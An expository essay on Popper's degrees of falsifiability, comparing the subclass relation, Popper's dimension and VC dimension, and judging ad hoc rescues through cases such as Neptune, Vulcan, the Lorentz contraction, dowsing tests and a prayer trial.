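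He came nearest to this in a remark on the history of astronomy. He wrote that Neo-Platonic worship of the sun's light inspired the Copernican system, because so noble a body had to be at the centre. The idea that the sun is noble forbids no observation, but it led to an arrangement of planets that can forbid many. Popper took this as an example of how "myths may develop testable components", and as a reason not to draw the line between science and myth too sharply. On this account, a myth can move towards science by degrees as people make it more definite. That would seem to help the priest of Neptune, who has also made his story more definite.

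The subclass definition is also not enough to separate science from myth by degree. The two theories about spectral lines are easy to compare because the precise one implies the vague one. But calling one theory well testable and another hardly testable requires a common standard when the two are about different things or contradict each other. Popper had argued in chapter 6 that no purely logical standard of this kind exists.

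### Grünbaum's objection

Pairs like the forecast and the strict Neptune claim are common. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued in three 1976 articles that Popper's definitions also fail to compare successive scientific theories. According to Worrall, Popper had claimed several times that a scientifically legitimate change of theory always increases content, whether scientists replace a whole theory or only revise an assumption used with it. Grünbaum objected that a new theory usually contradicts the old one.

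The eclipse test of 1919 illustrates the difficulty. Einstein's theory predicted about twice the shift that the older physics did. A measurement of the full shift would contradict the older physics but not Einstein's theory, and a measurement of half the shift would do the opposite. Each theory forbids something that the other permits, so neither is more falsifiable under the subclass definition.

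The same reasoning applies to any two consistent theories that disagree about the result of an observation. If one predicts a result and the other predicts that it will not occur, each permits what the other forbids. One theory can therefore include all of another's prohibitions only if the two do not conflict over observations, but scientists most need help choosing between theories that do conflict. Garcia-Duque acknowledges that theories cannot be compared this way unless the subclass relation holds between them, but is too generous in describing those that can be compared as genuine rivals.

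Popper noticed the logical fact on which the objection rests. In *Unended Quest*, he defined a theory's informative content as all the statements incompatible with it, and observed that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravitation each belong to the other's informative content. Since neither theory belongs to its own content, neither theory's content can include the other's. Popper instead concluded that Newton could not have known everything his own theory ruled out, because it ruled out Einstein's theory, which no one had yet thought of.

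Smaller changes to a theory raise the same problem. Worrall describes how astronomers in the early nineteenth century assumed there were seven planets, with Uranus the outermost. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and proposed an eighth planet, now called Neptune. The old assumption had ruled out any planet beyond Uranus, so the revised system contradicts it rather than simply adding content. Grünbaum's argument therefore applies again.

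Popper also tried comparing theories by the questions they answer. This looks more promising because theories that contradict each other can still answer the same question. For example, Newton's theory and Einstein's both predict how far the sun's gravity shifts the apparent positions of stars, but their predictions differ. Einstein's theory would have more content if it answered every question that Newton's does and others too.

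Worrall reports that Grünbaum thought this attempt failed just as badly, and agrees with him. One difficulty is that a question may contain an assumption that is true under only one of the theories. Newton's theory can explain why a single planet around a star would retrace the same ellipse for ever. Einstein's theory implies that the ellipse would slowly turn, so it leaves no such fact to explain. Worrall would count denying the assumption as an answer, just as a man who has never beaten his wife can truthfully answer no when asked whether he has stopped. But he thinks this makes comparing questions so similar to comparing consequences that Grünbaum's original objection returns.

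The trouble is easier to see with a contrived question, such as whether it is true that either Newton's theory is correct or a certain star has exactly five planets. Newton's theory implies that the answer is yes. Einstein's theory implies that Newton's is incorrect, so the answer depends on the number of planets, which Einstein's theory leaves open. Newton's theory therefore answers a question that Einstein's does not. A defender of Popper could refuse to count such artificial questions, but would then need a rule for distinguishing them from natural ones.

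In the bay example, comparing the theories by the questions they answer does give a result. The strict Neptune claim and the forecast each allow only one outcome, so each implies an answer to every yes-or-no question about which ships the storm strikes. The two theories therefore rank equally, and the comparison doesn't show that the forecast is more scientific.

Worrall still thinks the idea that science accumulates content is partly right, and he proposes a way to fix it. Galileo's law of free fall implies that a falling body's acceleration is constant. Newton's theory implies that it increases slightly as the body approaches the centre of the Earth, so the two conflict. But over a drop from the Leaning Tower of Pisa the increase is only about two parts in 100,000, far too little for Galileo to have measured. Newton's theory therefore implies a close substitute for Galileo's law, which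 nobody could have distinguished from the law itself by observing such a fall. Galileo's law does not imply anything like Newton's theory. Worrall finds a similar relation between Augustin Fresnel's theory of light and James Clerk Maxwell's. Some of Fresnel's equations follow unchanged from Maxwell's theory, although Fresnel took them to describe movements in an elastic ether, which the mature form of Maxwell's theory does not include.

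This gives a reasonable sense in which Newton's theory has more content than Galileo's law. Worrall doubts that Einstein's theory has more content than Newton's in any clear sense, as opposed to being accurate over a wider range. His repair works where the new theory at least approximately reproduces the old one's predictions. It does not apply to the two claims about the bay, because they disagree about whether the pious ship meets a storm at all. An observer on the shore could learn more from watching the two ships than from the definitions, because whatever happens will refute at least one of the claims.

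## Comparing theories by how many observations can refute them

The subclass relation leaves many pairs of theories unranked, so Popper also compared theories by the smallest number of observations that could refute them. Any two points lie on some straight line, so two observations cannot refute the claim that a graph is a straight line, but a third can if it lies off the line through the first two. Popper gave such a claim dimension 2. In general, a theory has dimension *d* if no *d* simple observations can refute it but some set of *d* + 1 can. The lower the dimension, the more falsifiable the theory.

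The physicist Philipp Frank noticed that very general principles, such as the conservation of energy, tend to become empty unless a few measurements are enough to describe the system under study. Popper concluded that the number of measurements affects testability, and that the subclass relation cannot reflect this.

### What counts as one observation

Counting observations requires a unit. "There is a glass of water here" could be one statement or two: there is a glass containing a fluid, and there is water. Popper saw no natural end to this splitting, so he did not look for absolutely simple statements. The investigator chooses a template, such as "At time *x* the planet *y* was at position *z*", and counts each way of filling it in as one observation. Popper called the statements that a template generates, together with their combinations, a field, and a theory has a dimension only relative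 to a field.

The choice of field changes the dimension of the claim that Neptune sends a storm on every ship that sails without a sacrifice. If each observation reports both the sacrifice and the weather for a voyage, a single observation can refute the claim, so its dimension is 0. If the temple records sacrifices and the harbour records weather, refuting the claim takes one entry from each, so its dimension is 1. In an appendix, Popper added conditions meant to prevent a theory from having two such fields, where one is made by combining statements from the other, but he called the definition provisional. It is safest to compare dimensions only when the template is the same.

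### Circles, ellipses and Kepler

For curves, Popper equated the dimension with the number of quantities that one can freely adjust, because each observed point fixes one of them.

| Curve | What one can adjust | Dimension | Points needed to refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | slope and height | 2 | 3 |
| Circle | centre (two coordinates) and radius | 3 | 4 |
| Parabola | tip (two coordinates), direction and width | 4 | 5 |
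| Ellipse | centre (two coordinates), length, width and direction | 5 | 6 |

The subclass relation ranks "The orbit is a circle" as more falsifiable than "The orbit is an ellipse". It cannot compare circles with parabolas, since neither is a kind of the other, but a comparison by dimension can. Dimension, however, misses some differences that the subclass relation captures. "All planets move in circles" and "All heavenly bodies move in circles" both have dimension 3, although the second forbids more. Popper used the subclass relation to break such ties.

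An astronomer can reduce the number of adjustable quantities in two ways. One way is to require a circular orbit to pass through a point where someone has seen the planet. This leaves two quantities instead of three, but it only adds a fact about one planet at one time. The other is to replace "ellipse" with "circle", which changes the theory itself. Popper distinguished the two because only the second makes the theory more testable.

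Popper used the table to explain Kepler's success. Kepler began with circles because he believed in the perfection of the heavens, not because he wanted a testable theory. But the circle was relatively easy to refute, and Popper called its refutation Kepler's first real success. It showed that the method could produce a definite answer, and the circle had already given some useful approximations. Popper thought Kepler might have failed with a less testable curve, because he was calculating from an Earth that was moving in an unknown way. Popper admitted that Kepler might have found his laws in another way. Kepler also had many more than six observations of Mars, so needing two fewer points can hardly have made the difference. If the circle helped, it probably did so by making the calculations manageable.

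### Simplicity as falsifiability

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. The usual advice is to choose the simplest, but it is hard to say what "simplest" means or why anyone should prefer it. Schlick thought the preference was partly practical and partly aesthetic. Popper proposed equating simplicity with degree of falsifiability. On this view, scientists should value simple theories because they say more and are easier to test, without having to assume that nature is simple.

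In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys had already measured a law's simplicity by how few adjustable quantities it has. They also held that simpler laws are more probable before any evidence comes in, whereas Popper thought that theories which say more are less probable. A circular orbit can't be more probable than an elliptical one, since a circle is a kind of ellipse, but Jeffreys could instead compare a circle with an ellipse that is not a circle. Neither of these includes the other, so the rules of probability allow either to be more probable. Popper replied that there are more ways to be a non-circular ellipse, but this settles the matter only if every way is equally probable. On Popper's view, simplicity makes a story about Neptune easier to test but no more likely to be true.

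In *On the Simplicity of Curve Hypotheses*, Kargopoulos praises this account for its clear criterion but notes that it applies clearly only to curves and, by extension, to laws that can be graphed. Most myths are not about curves, but a claim about when storms happen is similar enough for the criterion to apply, because an observer can record storm or calm for each day and compare the record with the claim.

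### Neptune's moods

Suppose a harbour master writes "storm" or "calm" in a book every evening, and a priest explains that storms come on the days when Neptune is angry. If Neptune's mood is free each day, ten days allow 1,024 different records, and some series of moods fits each of them. Every new observation brings a new mood to adjust, so no finite record can refute the priest. Strictly speaking, the claim has no dimension, because no number of observations is enough to make refutation possible. For convenience, we can call its dimension infinite, as Popper did with statements about chance.

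The priest can write down Neptune's mood on every past day. This resembles drawing a circle through a known point. It adds facts, but Neptune could still be in any mood tomorrow.

The Neptune myth is much more testable if Neptune follows a fixed rule. The claim that he strikes every ship that sails without a sacrifice has dimension 0 or 1, depending on the field, which is lower than the dimension of Kepler's circle. Dimensions from different fields are not strictly comparable, but by Popper's account the claim is simple and highly testable.

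Theories without gods can also have an infinite dimension. The harbour master might say that storms come when the air is "disturbed", with the storm as the only sign of disturbance, and no record could refute this either. Popper imagined particles moving entirely at random in a universe that lasts long enough for them to move, by coincidence, exactly as the law of gravity requires for a while. Someone could then "explain" gravity, or any other regularity, by saying that we live in such a period. Popper called this metaphysics and proposed a rule that scientists should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents.

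A theory may also permit an event because it is about something else. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) says that meteorology rules out a tropical storm and snowfall near New York within the same hour while astrology does not, and concludes that astrology is unfalsifiable. But chemistry does not rule out that weather either. In a 1972 note, Popper wrote that we can compare the testability of two theories only if they address at least some of the same problems. The priest and the harbour master meet this condition because both try to explain the same storms.

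### One number that can fit anything

The number of adjustable quantities depends on how someone writes a theory. Suppose a theory says that Neptune's moods repeat every seven days. It then has seven adjustable quantities, one mood for each day of the week. Since each mood is a yes-or-no choice, there are 128 possible weeks, and one whole number from 0 to 127 can specify any of them. Written this way, the theory permits exactly the same records but has one adjustable quantity instead of seven.

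The same trick works for a Neptune whose moods never repeat. The priest can claim that Neptune consults a secret number, written as an endless sequence of ones and zeros, and is angry on day *n* if the *n*th digit is a one. This theory has only one adjustable number, but it forbids nothing because every possible record matches some number. Popper's definition still gives the right answer, since no finite set of reports can refute the theory. A theory's dimension therefore can't be found by counting its adjustable quantities.

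An ordinary sine curve can do the same thing as the secret number, so the point holds even if nobody would accept a secret number as a scientific formula. Popper regarded laws of this shape as simple. He said that a logarithmic curve that may lie anywhere on the page has five adjustable quantities, but a law relating air pressure to height has fixed axes and may have only one. He thought the same of waves along a time axis.

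Suppose a theory says that the sea is calm whenever sin(*bt*) is positive and stormy whenever it is negative, where *t* is the time and *b* is the only adjustable number. Observers report a storm at *t* = 0.1, calm at 0.01 and a storm at 0.001. Setting *b* = 1011π fits all three:

- At *t* = 0.1, *bt* is 101.1π. The whole number before π, 101, is odd, so the sine is negative: storm.
- At *t* = 0.01, *bt* is 10.11π, and 10 is even, so the sine is positive: calm.
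- At *t* = 0.001, *bt* is 1.011π, and 1 is odd, so the sine is negative: storm.

Each of the first three digits of 1011 sets the weather at one of the times. With more digits, the theory can fit any weather at any number of additional times that follow the same pattern.

### The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is a measure that avoids this problem. It comes from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a rule that fits a sample will do on new cases, and is named after the two mathematicians who introduced it in 1971. Here a theory is a set of hypotheses, each of which gives every case one of two labels, such as "storm" or "calm". The set *shatters* a group of cases if, for every possible way of labelling the group, some hypothesis in the set gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group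 that the set shatters. If there is no largest group, it is infinite.

For example, suppose each hypothesis draws a straight line across a page and labels the points on one side "yes" and those on the other "no". These hypotheses can shatter three points that form a triangle, but not the four corners of a square, because no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. They cannot shatter any other four points either, so their VC dimension is 3.

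The seven-day Neptune theory has a VC dimension of 7, however the priest writes it. Its hypotheses can match any pattern of storms and calm over one week, but any eight days include two that fall on the same weekday, and no hypothesis allows a storm on one and calm on the other. The secret number and the sine curve both have infinite VC dimension.

Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that the VC dimension measures the simplicity of a set of hypotheses, not of each hypothesis in it. If the VC dimension is finite, and investigators draw enough cases independently from the same source, the hypothesis that best fits their sample will probably do almost as well on new cases as the best hypothesis in the set. But even the best one may predict poorly. For example, if storms have nothing to do with the days of the week, no hypothesis about which days Neptune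 sends them will forecast them well.

The VC dimension also shares one weakness with Popper's measure: it depends on what counts as one piece of data. Rewriting the hypotheses cannot change it, but treating every pair of observations as a single observation can. Steel made this point in 2009, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), a follow-up on regularization, cites it.

### Did Popper make a mistake?

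The two measures look very similar, but Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, found a difference. Popper's dimension *d* requires that *some* set of *d* + 1 observations can refute the theory, while VC dimension *d* requires that *every* set of *d* + 1 cases has a labelling that would refute it. A storm on one Monday and calm on the next are enough to refute the seven-day Neptune, so its dimension by Popper's definition is only 1.

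This causes trouble for Popper's table of curves. An ellipse crosses a straight line at most twice, so three observed points on a straight line refute "The orbit is an ellipse". Corfield and colleagues conclude that the claim's dimension is 2, not 5. The same reasoning gives 2 for circles and parabolas, so all four curves in the table have the same dimension. Allowing for measurement error helps only a little. Three points that are almost on a straight line may then lie on a very long ellipse, but four points still refute the claim if one of them is well inside the triangle formed by the others. This raises the dimension to 3 for ellipses, but also for circles and parabolas.

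The formal definition in Popper's appendix does not avoid the problem, because it too requires that no set of *d* observations conflict with the theory. His figures are correct for typical points, which do not line up or fall inside one another's triangles. The circle also remains more falsifiable than the ellipse by the subclass relation. But Popper introduced dimensions to compare circles with parabolas, and that comparison depends on an assumption he did not state.

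Corfield and colleagues offer two explanations. Popper may have made a mistake, as Peter Turney argued in 1991. Or he may have been thinking of a scientist who looks for the observation most likely to refute a theory, whereas learning theory usually deals with data that arrive at random. In their example, someone claims that a flat surface can separate men from women on a chart of weight, height and waist size. The VC dimension of such surfaces is 4. But a researcher who has measured a woman of 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm and a man of 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm can look for a woman of 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. Finding her would refute the claim, because the man lies on a straight line between the two women on the chart.

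Corfield and colleagues favour the charitable reading of Popper's aims but find no evidence that he saw the need for it in his definition. That reading fits his advice to seek the most severe tests, and it makes the sine curve less alarming. Their claim that such curves can match any finite set of points is too strong. If observers check the sea at *t* = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and find calm, calm, storm and calm, no value of *b* fits. An investigator who chooses evenly spaced times can therefore refute the theory with four observations, though one who cannot choose the times may never be able to.

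### Who chooses the observations

Later work made this difference exact. Dale (2022), in *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing*, proved that a finite VC dimension limits how long a passive observer may have to wait before a refutation becomes possible, whatever order the observations come in. For an experimenter who can choose what to observe, it is enough that a version of Popper's dimension stays finite as the evidence accumulates. Dale also measures a theory's risk by the share of possible records it rules out. After two weeks, the seven-day Neptune permits 128 of the 16,384 possible records, so it has ruled out more than 99 per cent, while the Neptune with free moods has ruled out none. *On the relations and differences between Popper dimension, exclusion dimension and VC-dimension* (2013) likewise finds that Popper's idea is closer to concepts from the theory of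 learners who can choose which cases to ask about than to VC dimension.

Sometimes the person who chooses the observations wants the theory to survive. In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) consider someone who promotes a theory by presenting evidence to a sceptic. They use the VC dimension as the largest sample size at which a theory is "never falsifiable". A priest of Neptune could be in the promoter's position. The table compares five versions of the priest's claim. One observation is a day's weather in the first three versions and a full report of a voyage in the last two.

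| Claim | Adjustable quantities | Dimension by Popper's definition | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune's mood is free each day | one per day | infinite | infinite |
| His moods follow one secret number | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| His moods repeat every seven days | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| He sends a storm on every ship that sails without a sacrifice | none | 0 | infinite |
| The same, and he strikes no other ship | none | 0 | 0 |

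The fourth row shows why it matters who chooses the observations. A sceptic can look for ships that sailed without a sacrifice, but a priest who reports only on ships that sailed after one can continue indefinitely without risking a refutation. The strict version in the last row removes this protection and gets the best possible score on all three measures.

These scores apply to a claim only as long as the person making it doesn't change it. If a ship sails without a sacrifice and comes home in calm weather, the priest may say that Neptune was asleep that day. If the priest can say this about any day he likes, the claim fits any weather, just as it would if Neptune's moods were unrestricted.

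## Excuses after a failed prediction

A priest who explains a failed prediction by saying that Neptune was asleep keeps his theory and changes something else. Physicists do this too, and they are sometimes right, so Popper could not simply ban it. He needed rules for telling good excuses from bad ones, and the most important rule uses degrees of falsifiability.

### Duhem's problem

To predict a storm for a particular ship, a follower of Neptune has to assume that the ship sailed without a sacrifice and that the crew would report any storm they met. Philosophers call such assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. If the crew reports fine weather, logic shows only that the myth or at least one of the auxiliary hypotheses is false. This is Duhem's problem, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who discussed it in a 1906 book.

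In section 18 of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper accepted that a false prediction refutes the whole system used to derive it, including the statements about starting conditions. Only a part of the system that played no role in the derivation is not refuted. Investigators then have to guess which of the remaining statements to change, and Popper thought they often rely on instinct, helped by further tests. He warned that the statement most worth changing may be one that looks harmless. For example, before Einstein, hardly anyone thought to question what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time.

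Newton's theory is easier to excuse after a failed prediction than the claim that Neptune sends a storm against every ship that sails without a sacrifice. A report that a ship sailed without a sacrifice and met no storm directly contradicts the claim about Neptune, so a priest can keep the claim only by disputing the report. But Newton's laws alone do not contradict any report of a planet's position, because an unseen body could be pulling on the planet. To get a contradiction, an astronomer must also assume a list of the bodies whose pull matters.

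### Four ways to save a theory

Some philosophers concluded that observation never refutes a law. Popper called them conventionalists and named Duhem, Henri Poincaré and Hugo Dingler as examples. On their view, scientists create the laws of nature and decide to keep them. For example, a clock counts as accurate only if its movements agree with the mechanics physicists have already adopted, so no clock could show that the mechanics is wrong.

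Popper thought that this position was consistent and that nobody was likely to find a contradiction in it. In section 19 he listed four ways in which a conventionalist can protect a theory. A priest of Neptune could use all of them after a careless ship's calm voyage:

- He can add an ad hoc hypothesis, one that has nothing to support it except the failure it explains. Neptune was asleep.
- He can change a definition. A vessel that Neptune spares is not really a "ship". Popper's scientific example was the view that lead by definition melts at about 335°C, so that a metal with another melting point would simply not be lead.
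- He can reject the observation by doubting the observer. The crew lied about the weather.
- He can doubt the theorist's skill. A wiser priest will one day show how the calm voyage follows from Neptune's nature.

Popper called these objections "incontestable" and conceded in section 20 that the logical form of a system of statements cannot settle whether the system is empirical, because people can always treat it as a set of definitions. One also has to know what methods they apply to it. The same statement about Neptune could therefore be empirical when one priest makes it and irrefutable when another does.

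Popper decided never to save a threatened system by making excuses, and he proposed rules against four kinds of excuse. People may make useful changes to a definition, but they must then examine the system again as if it were new. They must accept an experiment that others can repeat unless counter-experiments give reason to reject it. They may disregard promises about what theorists will derive in future. They may add an auxiliary hypothesis only if it does not lower the system's degree of falsifiability "but, on the contrary, increases it".

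Popper allowed an exception for statements about single events, such as the suggestion that a measurement nobody can repeat was a mistake. A priest may therefore dismiss one drunken captain's story of a calm voyage, but not the safe arrival of careless crews every week.

### What an excuse removes and what it adds

The rule about auxiliary hypotheses has a flaw if one measures falsifiability by the subclass relation. Grünbaum's argument applies here too. However good the rescue, the new system has to permit the observation that refuted the old one, so it can never forbid everything that the old one did.

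The degrees are more useful for comparing excuses with one another. Suppose that a ship sails on a Saturday without a sacrifice and has a calm voyage. Three priests revise the rule-bound claim:

| Revision | Voyages it now permits | What it newly forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Neptune may doze off at any moment, and only the calm shows it | every calm voyage without a sacrifice | nothing |
| Neptune spared this ship on this voyage | this one | nothing |
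| Neptune sleeps every Saturday, when no ship meets a storm | every calm Saturday voyage without a sacrifice | every storm at sea on a Saturday |

The first revision forbids nothing, so it ranks below the other two. The second and third are non-comparable, because a calm voyage on the following Saturday without a sacrifice would refute only the second, and a Saturday storm would refute only the third. Yet the third priest has taken a risk that the second has not. Popper's rule can capture this difference if it requires an excuse to forbid something that the old claim permitted. Nobody can count whether an excuse adds more prohibitions than it removes, but an excuse that adds none fails the rule by any measure.

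### The planets Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1820s, Uranus was clearly off its predicted path. The French astronomer Alexis Bouvard left open whether the old observations were wrong or some "foreign and unperceived cause" was acting on the planet. Adams and Le Verrier attributed the discrepancy to an undiscovered eighth planet and calculated where it should be. In Berlin on 23 September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope where Le Verrier had told him to look and found Neptune about one degree from the calculated position.

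Greg Mayer argues in a blog post on the case that this way of avoiding refutation was respectable because astronomers could test it without relying on Newton's laws. They needed the laws to work out where to look, but not to see whether a planet was there.

Popper thought that positing another planet to explain Uranus's orbit made the Newtonian system more falsifiable. Bamford (1989) disagrees in the doctoral thesis *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, arguing that the old system already contained an assumption about how many planets noticeably disturb Uranus. The new system merely raised that number by one, so the two assumptions are equally informative. Bamford accuses Popper of confusing growth in what astronomers knew with growth in what their system ruled out.

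Bamford is right if the comparison is with the system that had failed. But Bouvard's unperceived cause was also available as an excuse, and it ruled out very little. Finding no planet at the predicted position would refute "A planet at this position is pulling on Uranus", but not the weaker claim it implies, "Something unseen is pulling on Uranus". Adams and Le Verrier chose a way of saving Newton's laws that was unusually easy to refute.

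Degrees of falsifiability do not explain why astronomers blamed the list of planets rather than the law of gravitation. Mayer points to the law's record of success. Bamford adds that astronomers knew very little about the region beyond Uranus and had assumed mainly for convenience that it contained no further planet. Both are reasons to think one statement more likely to be false than the other, which Popper's degrees do not measure.

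Le Verrier tried the same kind of rescue again in 1859. Mercury's closest point to the sun was shifting by about 38 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) a century more than he could explain. He proposed that one or more small bodies were circling the sun inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the sun, and astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan. They searched near the sun during eclipses but, as Worrall recounts, found no such planet. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for Mercury's motion without one.

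Worrall treats the two proposals as the same kind of move, since both started from an anomaly and led to new predictions. Both are acceptable under Popper's rule, as they should be, because nobody could have known beforehand that only one of the planets existed. The next excuse for Mercury was weaker. In 1906 the German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger blamed thin clouds of dust around the sun, which a telescope could not rule out as easily as a planet.

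### A contraction that Popper misjudged

Popper's own example of a bad auxiliary hypothesis came from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light moves at a fixed speed *c* through an invisible medium, the ether. If the Earth moves through the ether at speed *v*, then light that travels a distance *L* and back should take different times in different directions:

- Along the Earth's motion, the time is (2*L*/*c*) / (1 − *v*²/*c*²).
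- At right angles to it, the time is (2*L*/*c*) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which is slightly shorter.

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared two beams of light sent along arms at right angles and did not find the expected difference. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently suggested that everything moving through the ether shrinks along its direction of motion by the factor √(1 − *v*²/*c*²). If *L* shrinks by this factor in the first formula, the two times become equal. At the speed at which the Earth circles the sun, the shrinkage is one part in 200 million, or about six centimetres for the whole Earth. A ruler laid along the arm would shrink too, so it could not reveal the change.

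In 1934 Popper wrote that this hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored the agreement between theory and experiment. Grünbaum corrected him in 1959. According to Giovanelli, in *Lorentz Contraction Vs. Einstein Contraction*, he drew attention to an experiment that Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had published in 1932, using an apparatus whose arms had different lengths. If the lengths are *L*₁ and *L*₂, the contraction does not make the two times equal. It leaves a difference of

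2(*L*₁ − *L*₂) / (*c*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)),

which should vary as the Earth turns and travels round the sun, because *v* varies. Kennedy and Thorndike did not find this variation. The contraction hypothesis had thus ruled out what they observed, at least if nothing else in the theory changed.

A defender of the ether can also suppose that moving clocks run slow by the same factor by which moving objects contract. This removes the variation that contraction alone predicts in the Kennedy-Thorndike experiment. The slowing was testable too, and in 1938 Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell found it in light from fast-moving atoms. Grünbaum showed that an ether theory with both amendments fits all the optical experiments that support special relativity. Philosophers have since disputed whether the Kennedy-Thorndike experiment differs enough from the Michelson-Morley experiment to count as a separate test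 of the contraction.

Popper accepted the correction in a footnote to the English edition. He added that the contraction hypothesis is still less testable than special relativity, and so may illustrate "degrees of adhocness". The rule can then be used to rank excuses as better or worse, instead of only to allow or forbid them.

It also does not explain why physicists disliked the hypothesis if they could test it. Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, argues that even Lorentz was dissatisfied because he had no good explanation of why bodies should shrink. In Smid's view, a solution is ad hoc if it does not show how the problem arose, or if nothing explains why the solution works, provided that one can reasonably ask for these explanations. Smid concludes that testability is irrelevant to whether a solution is ad hoc. The priest who says that Neptune sleeps on Saturdays would satisfy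 Popper's rule without explaining why a god should need to sleep then.

### The comet that nobody remembered

Immanuel Velikovsky, a twentieth-century writer, took ancient stories as records of real catastrophes. He held that a huge body broke away from Jupiter, passed close to the Earth in two separate periods and then became the planet Venus. He said these encounters parted the Red Sea and brought down the walls of Jericho. Events on that scale should have left records all over the world, but some peoples who kept good records did not mention them. Worrall reports that Velikovsky explained this by saying these peoples had found the events so terrible that they suffered from collective amnesia.

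Velikovsky's original theory, together with the assumption that people write down catastrophes, ruled out records that failed to mention one. The amnesia hypothesis permits such records in exactly the cultures where historians had found them. It does make a new prediction, that no record of the catastrophe will turn up in those cultures. But historians had probably already seen nearly all the records there were, so this prediction was unlikely to fail. If someone had found such a record, it would have refuted Velikovsky's excuse but supported his claim about the comet.

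### Dowsers in a barn

Dowsers claim to find underground water by walking over it with a stick or rod. Norton describes how the physicist William Barrett defended them in 1911 by suggesting that they were clairvoyant. If dowsing worked by electricity or magnetism, physicists could test it by shielding the water, but that test would not apply to clairvoyance. Barrett could have proposed a new test, for instance by predicting that dowsers would find water equally well on a map, but clairvoyance alone does not imply that they would.

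Whatever the mechanism, people can still check whether dowsers find water. In 1986, the German research ministry funded a large test that began with about 500 dowsers. A team of scientists in Munich, including the physicist Hans-Dieter Betz, chose 43 of the most promising for experiments in a barn. On the ground floor, the team moved a water pipe to random positions along a ten-metre line. On the floor above, a dowser walked along the same line and marked where the pipe seemed to be. The dowsers made 843 attempts over two years.

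In their 1990 report, the team found that most of these dowsers had shown no ability. But they thought a few had done too well in some series of attempts for chance to explain, and concluded that dowsing had a real core.

In *Water Dowsing* (1995), the American physiologist Jim Enright reanalysed the figures. He compared the dowsers with someone who always chooses the middle of the line. If the pipe is equally likely to be anywhere along the line, this person will miss it by 2.5 metres on average. The best dowser came only four millimetres closer, and the other five whom the team had singled out did worse than the person choosing the middle. The six also failed to repeat their good results in their other series. Enright objected too that the team had used an unusual statistical method it had not committed to beforehand. Betz and colleagues replied in 1996 that the effect persisted, and Enright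 answered in a note, *Dowsers Lost in a Barn*.

Enright has the better case, because one should expect a few good results from this many people. If none of the 43 had any ability and each took one test with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, about two would pass on average. The chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95⁴³, or 89 per cent.

The team's conclusion also shows how an excuse can look precise while removing most of a claim's falsifiers. Any failure among the 43 dowsers contradicts "Dowsers can locate water", but none contradicts "Some dowsers have the gift", because that is a purely existential statement. Naming the six dowsers and predicting that they will succeed next time would make the conclusion testable again, but their other series had already gone against that prediction.

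Betz also defended dowsing with results from the field, where the water is natural rather than piped. He reported that a project in Sri Lanka had drilled 691 holes with a dowser's help and found water in 96 per cent of them. Tests with pipes cannot refute the claim that dowsing works only on natural water. To compensate, the claim could forbid a new result about wells, such as a dowser's holes doing no better than nearby holes that drillers place by other means. Without such a comparison, a high success rate may show only that there was water almost everywhere.

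Believers in psychic powers have a more general excuse, that sceptical observers disturb the effect. Smid notes that a parapsychologist can cite many cases that fit this excuse, since the powers do tend to disappear when sceptics watch. The excuse adds a falsifier only if the parapsychologist accepts a test that could refute it. For example, an experimenter could hide a sceptic behind a screen in half of the trials, chosen at random, and compare the results. If the parapsychologist replies that the effect is also spoiled when a sceptic later reads the data, no experiment that sceptics examine can count against the claim.

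### Prayers for heart patients

The physician Herbert Benson and colleagues (2006) tested a claim about a god in *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP) in Cardiac Bypass Patients*. They randomly divided 1,802 patients at six American hospitals into three groups. They told two groups that strangers might or might not pray for them, and arranged prayers for only one of these groups. They told the third group that strangers would pray for them, and strangers did.

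Members of three Christian communities prayed for each patient for 14 days, beginning around the time of the operation. They knew only the patient's first name and last initial. They prayed in their own way but included a request for a quick recovery with no complications. The researchers recorded which patients had any complication within 30 days.

| What the patients heard | Did the strangers pray? | Patients with complications |
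|---|---|---|
| They might receive prayers | yes | 315 of 604 (52%) |
| They might receive prayers | no | 304 of 597 (51%) |
| They would receive prayers | yes | 352 of 601 (59%) |

The first two rows test the prayers themselves, because neither group knew whether strangers were praying for them. They show no benefit. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of five percentage points between groups of this size, so the trial makes a large benefit very unlikely but cannot exclude one of a point or two. Strictly speaking, no result could contradict the claim that prayer reduces the risk by some unspecified amount. A believer has to say how large the effect should be before a trial can contradict the claim.

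The researchers pointed out that they could not stop families and friends from praying, and almost all the patients expected such prayers. A believer could say that God had already heard enough prayers for every patient, so the extra ones made no difference. This excuse permits equal results in any trial where relatives pray, and by itself it forbids nothing new. The believer could make it bolder by claiming that each additional prayer helps, but then the first group should have done better than the second.

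The philosopher Richard Swinburne objected that God answers only prayers offered for good reasons, and that a random draw is not a good reason to pray for someone. This protects the claim that God answers prayers from every randomised trial, since the random draw is what makes the trial informative. Swinburne also holds that God may have good reasons to let people suffer, so an unanswered prayer from a loving relative would not count against the claim either. But this idea of God is older than the trial. Many believers had long thought that God is free to refuse and that people should not put him to the test. For them, the trial tested a more predictable god than the one they worship, and the result did not refute their claim because the claim had never ruled it out.

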